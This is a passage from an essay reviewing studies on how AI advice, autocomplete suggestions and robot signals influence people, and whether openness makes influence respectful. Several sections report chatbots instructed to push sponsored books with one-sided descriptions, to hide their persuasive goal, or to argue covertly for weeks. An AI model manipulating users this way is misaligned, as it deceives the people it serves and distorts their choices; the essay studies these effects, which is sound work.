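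People thought an adviser, whether human or language model, was less manipulative the more they felt it agreed with them. Not feeling manipulated is therefore weak evidence of having been treated with respect. Someone who hears only reassurance has nothing new to weigh, but may still leave feeling well advised.

### Following advice that is wrong

Over-reliance is clearest when researchers know that the advice is false. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked people difficult questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026) reports that, across their five experiments with 3,132 people, those who received wrong answers from an AI were right only a third as often, but more than twice as confident.

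Their deference is understandable, because someone who can't remember a shirt has nothing to check the AI's answer against. Their extra confidence is harder to excuse, since they had no evidence that the AI had got these questions right. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes similar results from other researchers, who call adopting an AI's answers without critical thought "cognitive surrender". Doing so made people more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong.

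Financial advice shows the same pattern, even when people can lose money by following it. In an experiment described by the University of Bayreuth (2026), participants chose between investment providers, one of which was always cheaper overall for the contribution they had picked. Some decided alone, while others had help from an AI chatbot, a chatbot affiliated with a bank, or a human adviser. The AI's advice improved decisions when it was correct and strongly misled people when it was biased. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 54% had already used AI to get information about investing.

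People do take some account of whether an AI has been reliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made a language model more persuasive but did not have that effect for human persuaders. Whether the persuader was arguing for the true answer had a clearer effect when the persuader was human. So participants seem to have relied more on reputation with the AI and more on the particular argument with the humans. Relying on a track record is reasonable and quite close to what Raz recommends, but it leaves people exposed when a usually reliable adviser is wrong.

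Advice can affect people even when they reject it. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports on an experiment with 440 people whose judgement conflicted with a computer's recommendation. Those who thought the recommendation came from an AI became less confident in their decisions, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. This may be reasonable, since a competent adviser's disagreement is a reason for doubt, and people who switch to its answer no longer face that disagreement. Still, people who decline advice may have the same options as before but feel less sure of choosing well among them.

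### Influence that people underestimate

If people knew how much an AI's advice was affecting them, they could correct for it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people know this, using the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. When the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT about the problem, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They showed some participants its advice for the sacrifice and others its advice against.

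The participants tended to agree with whichever advice they read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. About 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. Since the two groups gave different answers, many must have been wrong. The advice was open, came with reasons, and could be rejected, but these people couldn't tell that it had affected them. Its direction was also arbitrary, because the same model would have argued the other way on another occasion.

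*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. The chatbot's advice had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately, or on some decisions that involved negative emotions. People who were especially afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced by both kinds of adviser, whether or not they trusted AI. They seem to have followed the advice more because they needed reassurance than because they had assessed the adviser.

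Advice can even change how people see things. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the researchers had trained the AI on slightly biased human answers, and it said "more sad" about 65% of the time.

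When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched on 33% of trials and kept their own answer on the other two thirds. People who did the task without a partner switched on 4%. But participants also became more likely to call a group more sad *before* seeing the AI's answer, going from 50% of groups initially to 61% by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased.

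The AI gave no reasons that participants could question, so its output was closer to a bare recommendation than to reasoned advice. The study also suggests that declining individual pieces of advice may protect people less than it seems to. Glickman and Sharot note that learning from an AI can be rational if people think it is better at the task, and accurate AI systems improved people's judgements.

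An AI may not need to recommend anything to have this kind of authority. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people that used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The prediction is fixed before the participant chooses, and the participant doesn't know it. Whatever Box B contains, taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking Box B alone.

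In one experiment, 41% of people left the guaranteed dollar behind when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, against 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger one, the figures were 42–45% and 15%. Some philosophers defend taking only Box B, on the grounds that one's choice is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. But even on that reasoning, it pays with these amounts only if the prediction is right more than two thirds of the time:

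3 × *p* > 1 + 3 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3

Participants in the larger experiment estimated, on average, that the AI was right about 62% of the time, and those who took one box didn't give reliably higher estimates than those who took both. The experiment involved no real prediction, and Naito and Shirado told participants nothing about the system's accuracy, so the word "AI" was enough to make some of them give up money. In hypothetical scenarios, human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI, so people evidently don't defer only to machines in this way.

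### Whether explanations help

Giving people reasons for a recommendation can increase their over-reliance on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

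This is a problem for the view that advice is respectful because it gives reasons. Participants could have used an explanation to test the answer, but they often seem to have taken its presence as a sign that the answer was good. Sources and contradictions gave them something easier to check.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports more hopeful results from five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied too much on the AI partly because checking its answers was hard work. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult maze much easier to check, and people were also more careful when more money was at stake. This suggests that people often ignore reasons because examining them isn't worth the effort, rather than because they can't. Verifying a paragraph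 about drug interactions might take an afternoon, far longer than the few seconds needed to check a highlighted path through a maze.

### What the adviser can answer for

These findings weaken the argument that advice respects autonomy more than steering does. That argument relies on advice giving people a chance to judge a claim and refuse it, but people may not take that chance. A stated reason can influence someone in much the same way as a friendly banker or the word "AI" does, so receiving advice doesn't show that someone reasoned their way to the result.

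The defender can fairly reply that respect depends on what the adviser does, not on how the hearer responds. A doctor who explains both treatments and asks for questions has respected the patient, even if the patient shrugs and says "whatever you think". The patient may have excellent reasons to defer, and is free to defer out of laziness too. Likewise, an adviser has not disrespected someone who hears good advice and ignores it. Respect for reasoning, as defined earlier, requires only that the person be *able* to weigh what matters.

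But this defence can also apply to actions. In visible demonstration, the robot has done as much for a partner who never looks at the screen as the doctor has done for the patient. If the hearer's response doesn't count against advice, the partner's response can't count against an action that offers the same opportunity.

On this reply, what the adviser knows about its hearers also matters, because it affects what the adviser ought to do. A doctor who notices that a patient agrees to everything has a reason to slow down. A human adviser with a few dozen clients might miss this, but a company whose assistant talks to millions of people can measure how often they accept wrong answers. Suppose the company finds that fluent explanations make users accept doubtful answers, and adds more such explanations for that reason. Every explanation might be sincere and relevant, but the company would be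 using reasons as levers, as Mills says manipulators do.

A more respectful adviser would help people give its advice the weight it deserves. At the doorway, the robot could mention that its camera gets about one exit in ten wrong from this angle, and that the person can better judge how heavy the table feels.

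## Experiments that set words against actions

People often follow bad advice, but that doesn't tell us whether silent steering would have respected their autonomy any more. To test this, an experiment has to keep the AI, its aim and the task the same and change only how the AI influences people. A few studies come close. Most of them measure how many people change course or understand the AI, and some also ask whether people trust it or feel in control. None of these is the same as autonomy, because someone can change course for bad reasons, trust an AI that is misleading them, or feel in control of a choice that somebody else arranged.

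### A robot that could act or speak

The 2017 table-carrying experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues is an unusually direct comparison of a robot's commands and its physical actions. In their model, a person starts with a plan, such as turning the table anticlockwise, and may switch to the robot's plan. The person switches with probability α if the robot acts against their plan, and with probability *c* if it gives a command. The robot estimates both probabilities from the person's behaviour and decides whether to act, speak or give way.

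Suppose the robot gives equal probability to α being 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so it puts the chance of the person switching at 0.5. It tries its own turn and the person doesn't switch. A person refuses with probability 1 − α, so by Bayes' rule the five values now have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The robot's estimate of the chance of switching falls to 0.25.

In the researchers' simulations, the robot got 20 points for finishing with the turn it preferred and 15 for finishing with the other, and each step of delay cost a tenth of the value. In a simplified version where the robot can try once more and then has to give way, another try is worthwhile if

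0.9 × [20*p* + 15(1 − *p*)] > 15, so *p* > 1/3

where *p* is the chance that the person switches. The robot should therefore insist at 0.5 and stop at 0.25, unless it thinks a command has more than a one-in-three chance of working. The calculation treats acting and speaking as two ways to get the same result. It has no term for whether the person understands why the turn is better, or for how much they dislike it.

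The experiment had 151 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and clicked buttons to turn the table. The researchers started the table at a slight angle that made the robot's less favoured turn look shorter, so that people would choose it. When the person and the robot chose opposite turns, the table didn't move. A follow-up with 52 more people tested a more assertive wording.

| What the robot could do | People who adapted |
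|---|---|
| Act only | 60% |
| Act, or say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Act, or say "I know the best way of doing the task" (follow-up) | 90% |
| Act, or give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

Commands clearly worked better than either actions alone or "I think I know". The differences between 60% and 79%, and between 79% and 90%, could be due to chance. Some people in the command group gave way after the first clash, before the robot had said anything. So the experiment shows what happens when a robot that acts can also speak, but not what words do without actions.

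No version of the robot gave the real reason, which was that it couldn't otherwise see the door properly. The most effective wording gave people the least to assess. "I know the best way" is at least a claim, but people couldn't check it and many didn't believe it. One participant complained that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me", and another suspected that someone had programmed it to oppose them. Some people who heard the command supplied a reason for it themselves, and one guessed correctly that the robot "wanted to see the doorway".

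These people assumed that the robot had a good reason, and it did. They might have complied just as readily if it hadn't. They also had little to lose by switching, since their preference came mostly from the angle of the table. Someone with a bad knee who didn't want to walk backwards might have been less willing to follow the robot's command.

Participants also rated the robot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Ratings for the commanding robot and the silent one were equivalent, to within half a point. The researchers couldn't establish equivalence for the robot that said "I think I know", and concluded that it had failed to keep people's trust. But failing to establish equivalence doesn't show that people trusted this robot less.

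Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest testing a more informative statement, such as telling people that the robot's forward camera can't see the door. They contrast their results with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which messages like "There is an obstacle ahead" improved people's driving, while messages only about what the car was doing made it worse. Those drivers could see the obstacle for themselves. When the cause of a robot's behaviour is less obvious, Nikolaidis and colleagues recommend that the robot show people why its plan is best, as the screen does in visible demonstration, instead of just telling them.

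The model also takes for granted that the robot is the better guide, an assumption that Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, question. Their robot helps a person carry a stick past an obstacle, and neither of them has the job of leading. The robot estimates how unsure the person is about which side they will pass on, using a standard measure called entropy:

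*H* = −Σ P(side) × log P(side)

With the logarithm in base 2, *H* is 1 when both sides are equally likely and about 0.47 when one side has a 90% chance. The robot's movements must both make progress and lower *H*. In a study with 24 people, teams performed better with this robot than with robots that were not designed to lower *H*, and people found it more fluent and competent. The study did not include a talking robot for comparison. This robot influences people by making the shared plan easier to read, whereas the self-driving car in the BAIT study influenced them by becoming unpredictable.

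### Telling people what the robot will do

Robots can also convey their own intentions through either channel. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018), Yuhang Che, Allison Okamura and Dorsa Sadigh had 12 people walk across a room while a small wheeled robot crossed their path. The robot sometimes meant to go first and sometimes to let the person go first. One version of the robot only avoided collisions. Another predicted how the person would respond and adjusted its speed and direction accordingly. A third did the same but could also signal through a vibrating device that the person wore. One long buzz meant the robot would go first, and three short ones meant the person could.

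| Robot's behaviour | Person passed in front when the robot meant to yield | Person passed in front when the robot meant to go first | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided collisions | 33% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Adjusted its movements | 72% | 50% | 4.6 |
| Adjusted its movements and sent signals | 94% | 11% | 6.6 |

When the robot planned to go first, people who had only its movements to go on did no better than chance. A buzz from the robot gave them the information they needed, and they trusted it much more. The buzz worked because the researchers had taught people what it meant, so the advantage comes from an explicit signal with an agreed meaning, whether or not it uses words.

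The researchers also simulated a robot that signalled that it would go first but then slowed down to let the person pass. The simulated person initially believed the signal but began to doubt it as the robot slowed. People can therefore use a robot's actions to check what it tells them, which is a reason to want both channels.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several kinds of signal on a four-legged robot. They showed 210 people short videos and asked what the robot would do next. People answered correctly 88% of the time when the robot displayed text such as "TURNING LEFT" and 82% when it spoke the same phrases. They were right 58% of the time when it used lights and 44% when it used body movements, such as leaning or bowing. With no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the six possible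 answers.

Language worked much better than body movements, though the comparison probably favoured language. The researchers hadn't optimised the robot's movements, and participants watched videos at home, where they didn't have to hear the robot over traffic or read its display from behind. People were about three times as accurate with body movements as with no signal, but slightly less confident, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 4.7. Differences in trust were too small to be reliable.

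Both experiments support the idea that explicit signals make a robot easier to understand. But they tested whether people could tell what a robot was going to do, not whether the robot persuaded them that the action was a good idea.

Talking also takes up people's attention. Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 16 people play a cooking game with four versions of an AI partner. One was silent, one replied only to requests, one suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, and one gave instructions for every small task. As the kitchens got harder, people increasingly preferred a partner that offered help. In easy kitchens they disliked frequent advice. When the task was too hard for the language model, its constant and often mistaken instructions held the team back, and people had to spend time working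 out which ones made sense. A robot that explained every move would show its partner respect in one way but make it harder for them to think.

### Finishing someone's sentence

Writing assistants allow a different comparison, because people can encounter the same argument as a text to read or as a suggested ending to a sentence they are writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

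*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others had an AI assistant that kept suggesting phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could insert by pressing the tab key. Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant.

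Afterwards, the people with autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who had written unaided, or about an eighth of the scale's full range. The fixed list had a weaker effect. In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with the biased assistant shifted towards its view, while those of people without it didn't change.

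Autocomplete, like the nutrition label, influences people through words without openly advising them. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued, "the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment". If the assistant had said this as its own opinion, it would have been giving the participant a reasoned argument. But "my" refers to the participant, so the assistant is offering them something to say, not recommending anything to them. It doesn't invite their trust in Hinchman's sense, and if a reader objects to the sentence, the participant will have to defend it.

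The fixed list is closer to advice, because it presents the arguments as arguments. The experiment used the same medium and similar content for both forms, and the less advice-like form had more influence. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded that the information in the suggestions didn't fully explain their effect. However, people read the list before they began writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so repetition may account for some of the difference.

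Around 30% of the people with autocomplete in the testing experiment accepted none of its suggestions, but the shift occurred among them too. They weren't a random sample, since they had chosen to reject the suggestions, but people who reject everything an AI offers probably disagree with it more than average, which would tend to hide a shift instead of creating one. Turning down every suggestion didn't fully protect them, just as overruling the AI didn't fully protect participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment.

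About three quarters of people called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the experiment on four topics, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

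One possible explanation is that a warning tells people the arguments are slanted but doesn't supply the missing ones. A writer who knows the assistant favours testing may still think mostly of arguments for testing. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared alongside the assistant's suggestions, but the experiments didn't try this.

She offers three explanations for the shift itself. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. The last fits best with the results for people who accepted none of the AI's text, because it doesn't require the AI's words to end up in their essays.

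Interviews with writers also support it. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote about social media with a biased assistant and then watched a replay of the session. The suggestions appeared when people stopped typing for a second or two, often to think. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." Another typed faster to keep the assistant from interrupting. One writer described the suggestions as "more like a default".

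The writers mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, and less often whether it was the point they most wanted to make. One had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, 829 of them with an assistant. In that experiment, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Bhat and colleagues found that seeing suggestions about a topic strongly predicted whether the topic appeared in the final essay, even after accounting for text people had accepted directly.

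These writers were reasoning, in that they checked each sentence against their beliefs and rejected some. But the assistant strongly influenced which considerations they checked by making its suggestions first. Anna did much the same to Bob by leaving out facts about fetal development, except that nobody stopped the writers from thinking of other arguments.

### Putting a book first or recommending it

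A shopping assistant can steer people by arranging the options or by talking about them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared the two by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. Some used a chatbot that put sponsored books first in a row of recommendations but described every book neutrally. Others used a chatbot that arranged the books the same way and also had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones.

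| | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, with persuasion | 61.2% | about −5 points |

The two chatbots differed only in their instructions about what to say, so the 34-point gap comes from a very clean comparison. Placing a book first steers people through an action, but a weaker one than pre-filling their choice, which takes effect if they do nothing. These readers still had to pick a book. Random choice would have produced 20%, so the placement had very little effect, and in the search engine's case the difference from 20% could have been chance.

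The persuasive chatbot mostly gave one-sided advice. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it often added caveats about the unsponsored books. It rarely fabricated claims. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had warned them against the alternatives or described those books without enthusiasm. But the chatbot chose its own tactics, so something else about those conversations may have made people easier to persuade.

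In this task, speaking was more effective than silently rearranging the options, and less respectful of autonomy. People who saw a row of neutral descriptions could compare the books on equal terms, while those who talked to the persuasive chatbot had a distorted picture of most of them. This result is a counterexample to the strong claim, and it will also be a problem for the weak claim if much AI advice ends up coming from sellers.

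After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions of the experiment. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion produced genuine conviction. That interpretation seems generous, because most people preferred the dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Someone can also be truly enthusiastic about a book because nobody described the others fairly.

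People then learned which books were sponsored and could decide again. The share keeping their book fell by five points from about a third, a drop of roughly one in seven. This second decision is a better measure of respect for reasoning than the first, because it shows whether people stand by a choice once they know how somebody influenced it. It is still imperfect, since some people may have wanted the book but resented the trick.

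### Feeling in control

The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject or delete any suggestion. One explained, "I can always change it," but acknowledged having "deviated from my original neutral stance". The suggestions affected what the writers wrote even though they were free to edit it.

People can also feel less in control when an AI helps them do what they want. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes an experiment in which a little computer assistance supported people's sense of agency but a lot reduced it, even when it helped them reach their goals. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers felt less ownership of texts they had written with AI suggestions, although they had asked for the suggestions and were responsible for the final draft. For cover letters, their sense of ownership fell by about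 0.85 points.

People's sense of ownership rose again, by about 0.43 points, when the AI imitated a sample of their own writing. People may welcome this, but imitating their style doesn't change who thought of the sentence. A company could use imitation to make people feel more like authors without giving them more say over the content.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that people don't gain control over what an AI does just by keeping the final choice over whether to use something it has made. It looks instead at whether they can revise an earlier instruction and have the AI follow the new one. In the doorway example, the question would be whether the robot turns back when the person agrees to its plan but then finds the table too heavy.

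Researchers could test autonomy more directly by varying the reasons to follow the robot as well as the way it influences people. In the table task, the robot's preferred turn was always the better one, so people who understood why and people who just did as they were told would have behaved identically. A new experiment could let the robot see the door equally well from either side in half the trials, and give some participants a good reason not to walk backwards. People who weighed these considerations would follow the robot in some trials and refuse in others. A bare command or a hidden push would probably sway people about equally often in every trial. An explanation might help people weigh the reasons, but so might a silent robot with a screen showing what its camera could see.

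## Whether it matters that people know they are being influenced

A robot that shows its partner what its camera sees seems much more respectful than one that secretly pushes its partner. Neither robot speaks, so the difference can't be explained by whether the influence comes through words or actions. The obvious alternative explanation is openness, meaning whether people know, or could easily find out, that somebody is influencing them, how, and for what purpose. If openness is what matters, advice respects autonomy more than silent steering only to the extent that advisers are more open than silent agents.

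### Knowing that, how and why

Influence can be open to different degrees. A person may know that an AI is influencing them, how it is doing so, and for what purpose, and they can know some of these without the others.

| | Knows that | Knows how | Knows why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided advice | Yes | No, since they don't know the robot left out the weight | Yes, if the robot mentions its sensors |
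| A hotel recommendation that earns a secret commission | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| "I am going to push against that turn" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden resistance | No | No | No |

Advice guarantees only that people know someone is trying to influence them. The user who gets the hotel recommendation doesn't know about the commission, and may not know how the assistant chose its words. For instance, the company could have tested fifty phrasings and kept the one that sold the most rooms.

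Sensors give an AI more ways to hide its methods. In an experiment for *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued aloud with a chatbot that took the opposite side on topics such as the cost of living. The experimenter told them only just before the third of four conversations that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size. If a chatbot secretly used such signals to pick its arguments, people would know that it was arguing with them but not how it chose what to say.

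### Manipulation as hidden influence

Some philosophers think that hiding an influence is what makes it manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known defence of this view in *Online Manipulation*. On their account, an influence is hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become so. Their examples include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and software that nudges workers. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

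This account explains why manipulation would threaten autonomy. If governing yourself involves reflecting on what influences you, you can't do it when you never notice the influence. The words "couldn't easily" separate influences people merely overlook from those they would struggle to discover. Someone who sees the step by the doorway may not wonder who switched on the lamp, but they could work it out or ask. The readers who chose from a list with sponsored books at the top could see which book came first, but had no easy way to discover that the order was advertising.

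*Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks that online technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. It is easier to accept that a manipulated person is still autonomous in their life as a whole than in a single choice that somebody else has secretly arranged.

Guilt trips, peer pressure and a teenager's nagging for a phone are a bigger problem for the account, because people commonly call these tactics manipulative even though they are hard to miss.

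Two philosophers try to defend the account by focusing on hidden intentions instead of hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This is partly plausible, because people who misunderstand what somebody wants may not think hard about whether to resist. Iago fits the description, since Othello takes him for a friend. The teenager doesn't fit it, and neither do adolescents who press a friend to smoke, because everyone involved knows what they want. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions. But a teenager who couldn't plausibly deny wanting the phone might still get it by nagging.

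A guilt trip can hide the fact that the guilt is out of proportion to what the person did. That would answer one of the three counterexamples to the view that manipulation is always hidden, but nagging doesn't seem to hide anything. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk concludes that manipulation is only sometimes hidden, and proposes that manipulators have carelessness in common. If he is right that manipulation isn't always hidden, an AI can't avoid manipulating people just by being open with them.

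### Imagining that the secret comes out

A related practical test is whether the influence would still work if the person found out about it. The philosopher Alan Strudler suggested that someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Hidden resistance fails the test, because a person who discovered the pushing would stop blaming the table. The handkerchief that Grice's murderer leaves for the detective also fails. The lamp passes because the step is just as dangerous no matter who lit it.

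The test is attractive because it applies equally to words and actions and doesn't require an AI to explain itself constantly. A robot arm that curves its path to show which block it will pick up doesn't need to announce the curve, because the curve would work just as well if people knew about it.

The result of the test can depend on how much we imagine the person being told. Suppose a doctor quotes only survival rates to make surgery more attractive. The patient already knows that the doctor is giving them information, but if they also learned that the doctor chose those figures for their effect, they might ask for the death rates and reconsider. For the test to be useful, we have to imagine the person knowing everything they would consider relevant about the influence, including its method and purpose.

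But an influence can pass the test without being respectful. Nagging passes, and so does the self-driving car that cuts into a lane and leaves the other driver to brake. The prosecutor who designs an investigation to get as many convictions as possible also passes, because the judge in that example already knows exactly how the investigation works.

### Labels, cards and warnings

Experimenters can run a version of this test by telling only some people about an influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with 1,500 UK adults and 60 policy issues. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had instructions to argue for a particular policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a permanent banner with the words "AI-generated". The third saw the same label,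 and their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, although nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. Few people learned anything from it, since 98–99% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which has required chatbot providers since August 2026 to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The rule may still help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human, though few participants made that mistake.

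The instructions halved the shift. People who read them also silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label. This supports Belohrad's idea that people scrutinise an influence less when they don't know the intention behind it.

It is less clear which part of the card mattered. The researchers had presented the conversation to all three groups as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without a label had a strong hint about the chatbot's purpose. The card added the details and revealed that someone had told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. People may have reacted mainly to the attempted concealment, in which case a campaign that had concealed nothing might have lost less by being open.

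Much vaguer warnings can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing or one of fifteen other political questions with a language model that usually argued against their initial view. Beforehand, some people read a short warning that language models make mistakes, can have motives besides giving accurate information, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some also learned which way the model would argue.

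Overall, the warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48%. The general warning alone cut it by 46%, and naming the model's direction had no detectable further effect. Participants could probably already tell the direction from the model's first reply. They may have benefited more from a reminder that true statements can be selective. Their trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly, so the warning doesn't seem to have worked by making them suspicious of everything an AI tells them.

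Warnings about biased autocomplete, by contrast, made no difference. Perhaps people find it easier to argue with a chatbot's reply than with a sentence that appears in the middle of their own essay.

Disclosure also seems to do little when an AI has strong evidence on its side. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI that tried to change their minds. The usual version reduced their belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, the reduction was 9.1 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The reduction shrank much more, to 3.8 points, when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments.

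The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so the announcement may have had some effect. But Costello and colleagues put the probability that at least half of the reduction remained at 97% or more. Openness may remove the influence of slanted arguments and leave that of good evidence alone, but the comparison among the three studies is only suggestive, because the researchers disclosed different things and the political chatbots also relied heavily on facts.

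There is also evidence that a warning can weaken good arguments. In an experiment with 2,144 people, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk with each person about a misconception they held about economic policy. ChatGPT was less able to correct people who had heard that it was biased against their party. So a drop in persuasion isn't always a gain for reasoning. Some of the people who changed their views less in the other two studies may have resisted a one-sided argument, while others may have dismissed facts they should have considered.

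Knowing that the other party is an AI may even make people less critical. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and were persuaded more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Other research cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people were about equally persuaded whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI. Neither result suggests that simply labelling an AI would make people think harder.

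### Eight weeks against one conversation

Hidden persuasion was less powerful than open persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). One might expect it to be much more powerful if openness makes people more careful. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

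Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while an openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies.

These figures don't show that hiding an influence makes it weaker, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. Isolating the effect of openness would have required giving two groups the same arguments for the same length of time and telling only one what the chatbot was doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closer to that, and in their study the more open version persuaded people less.

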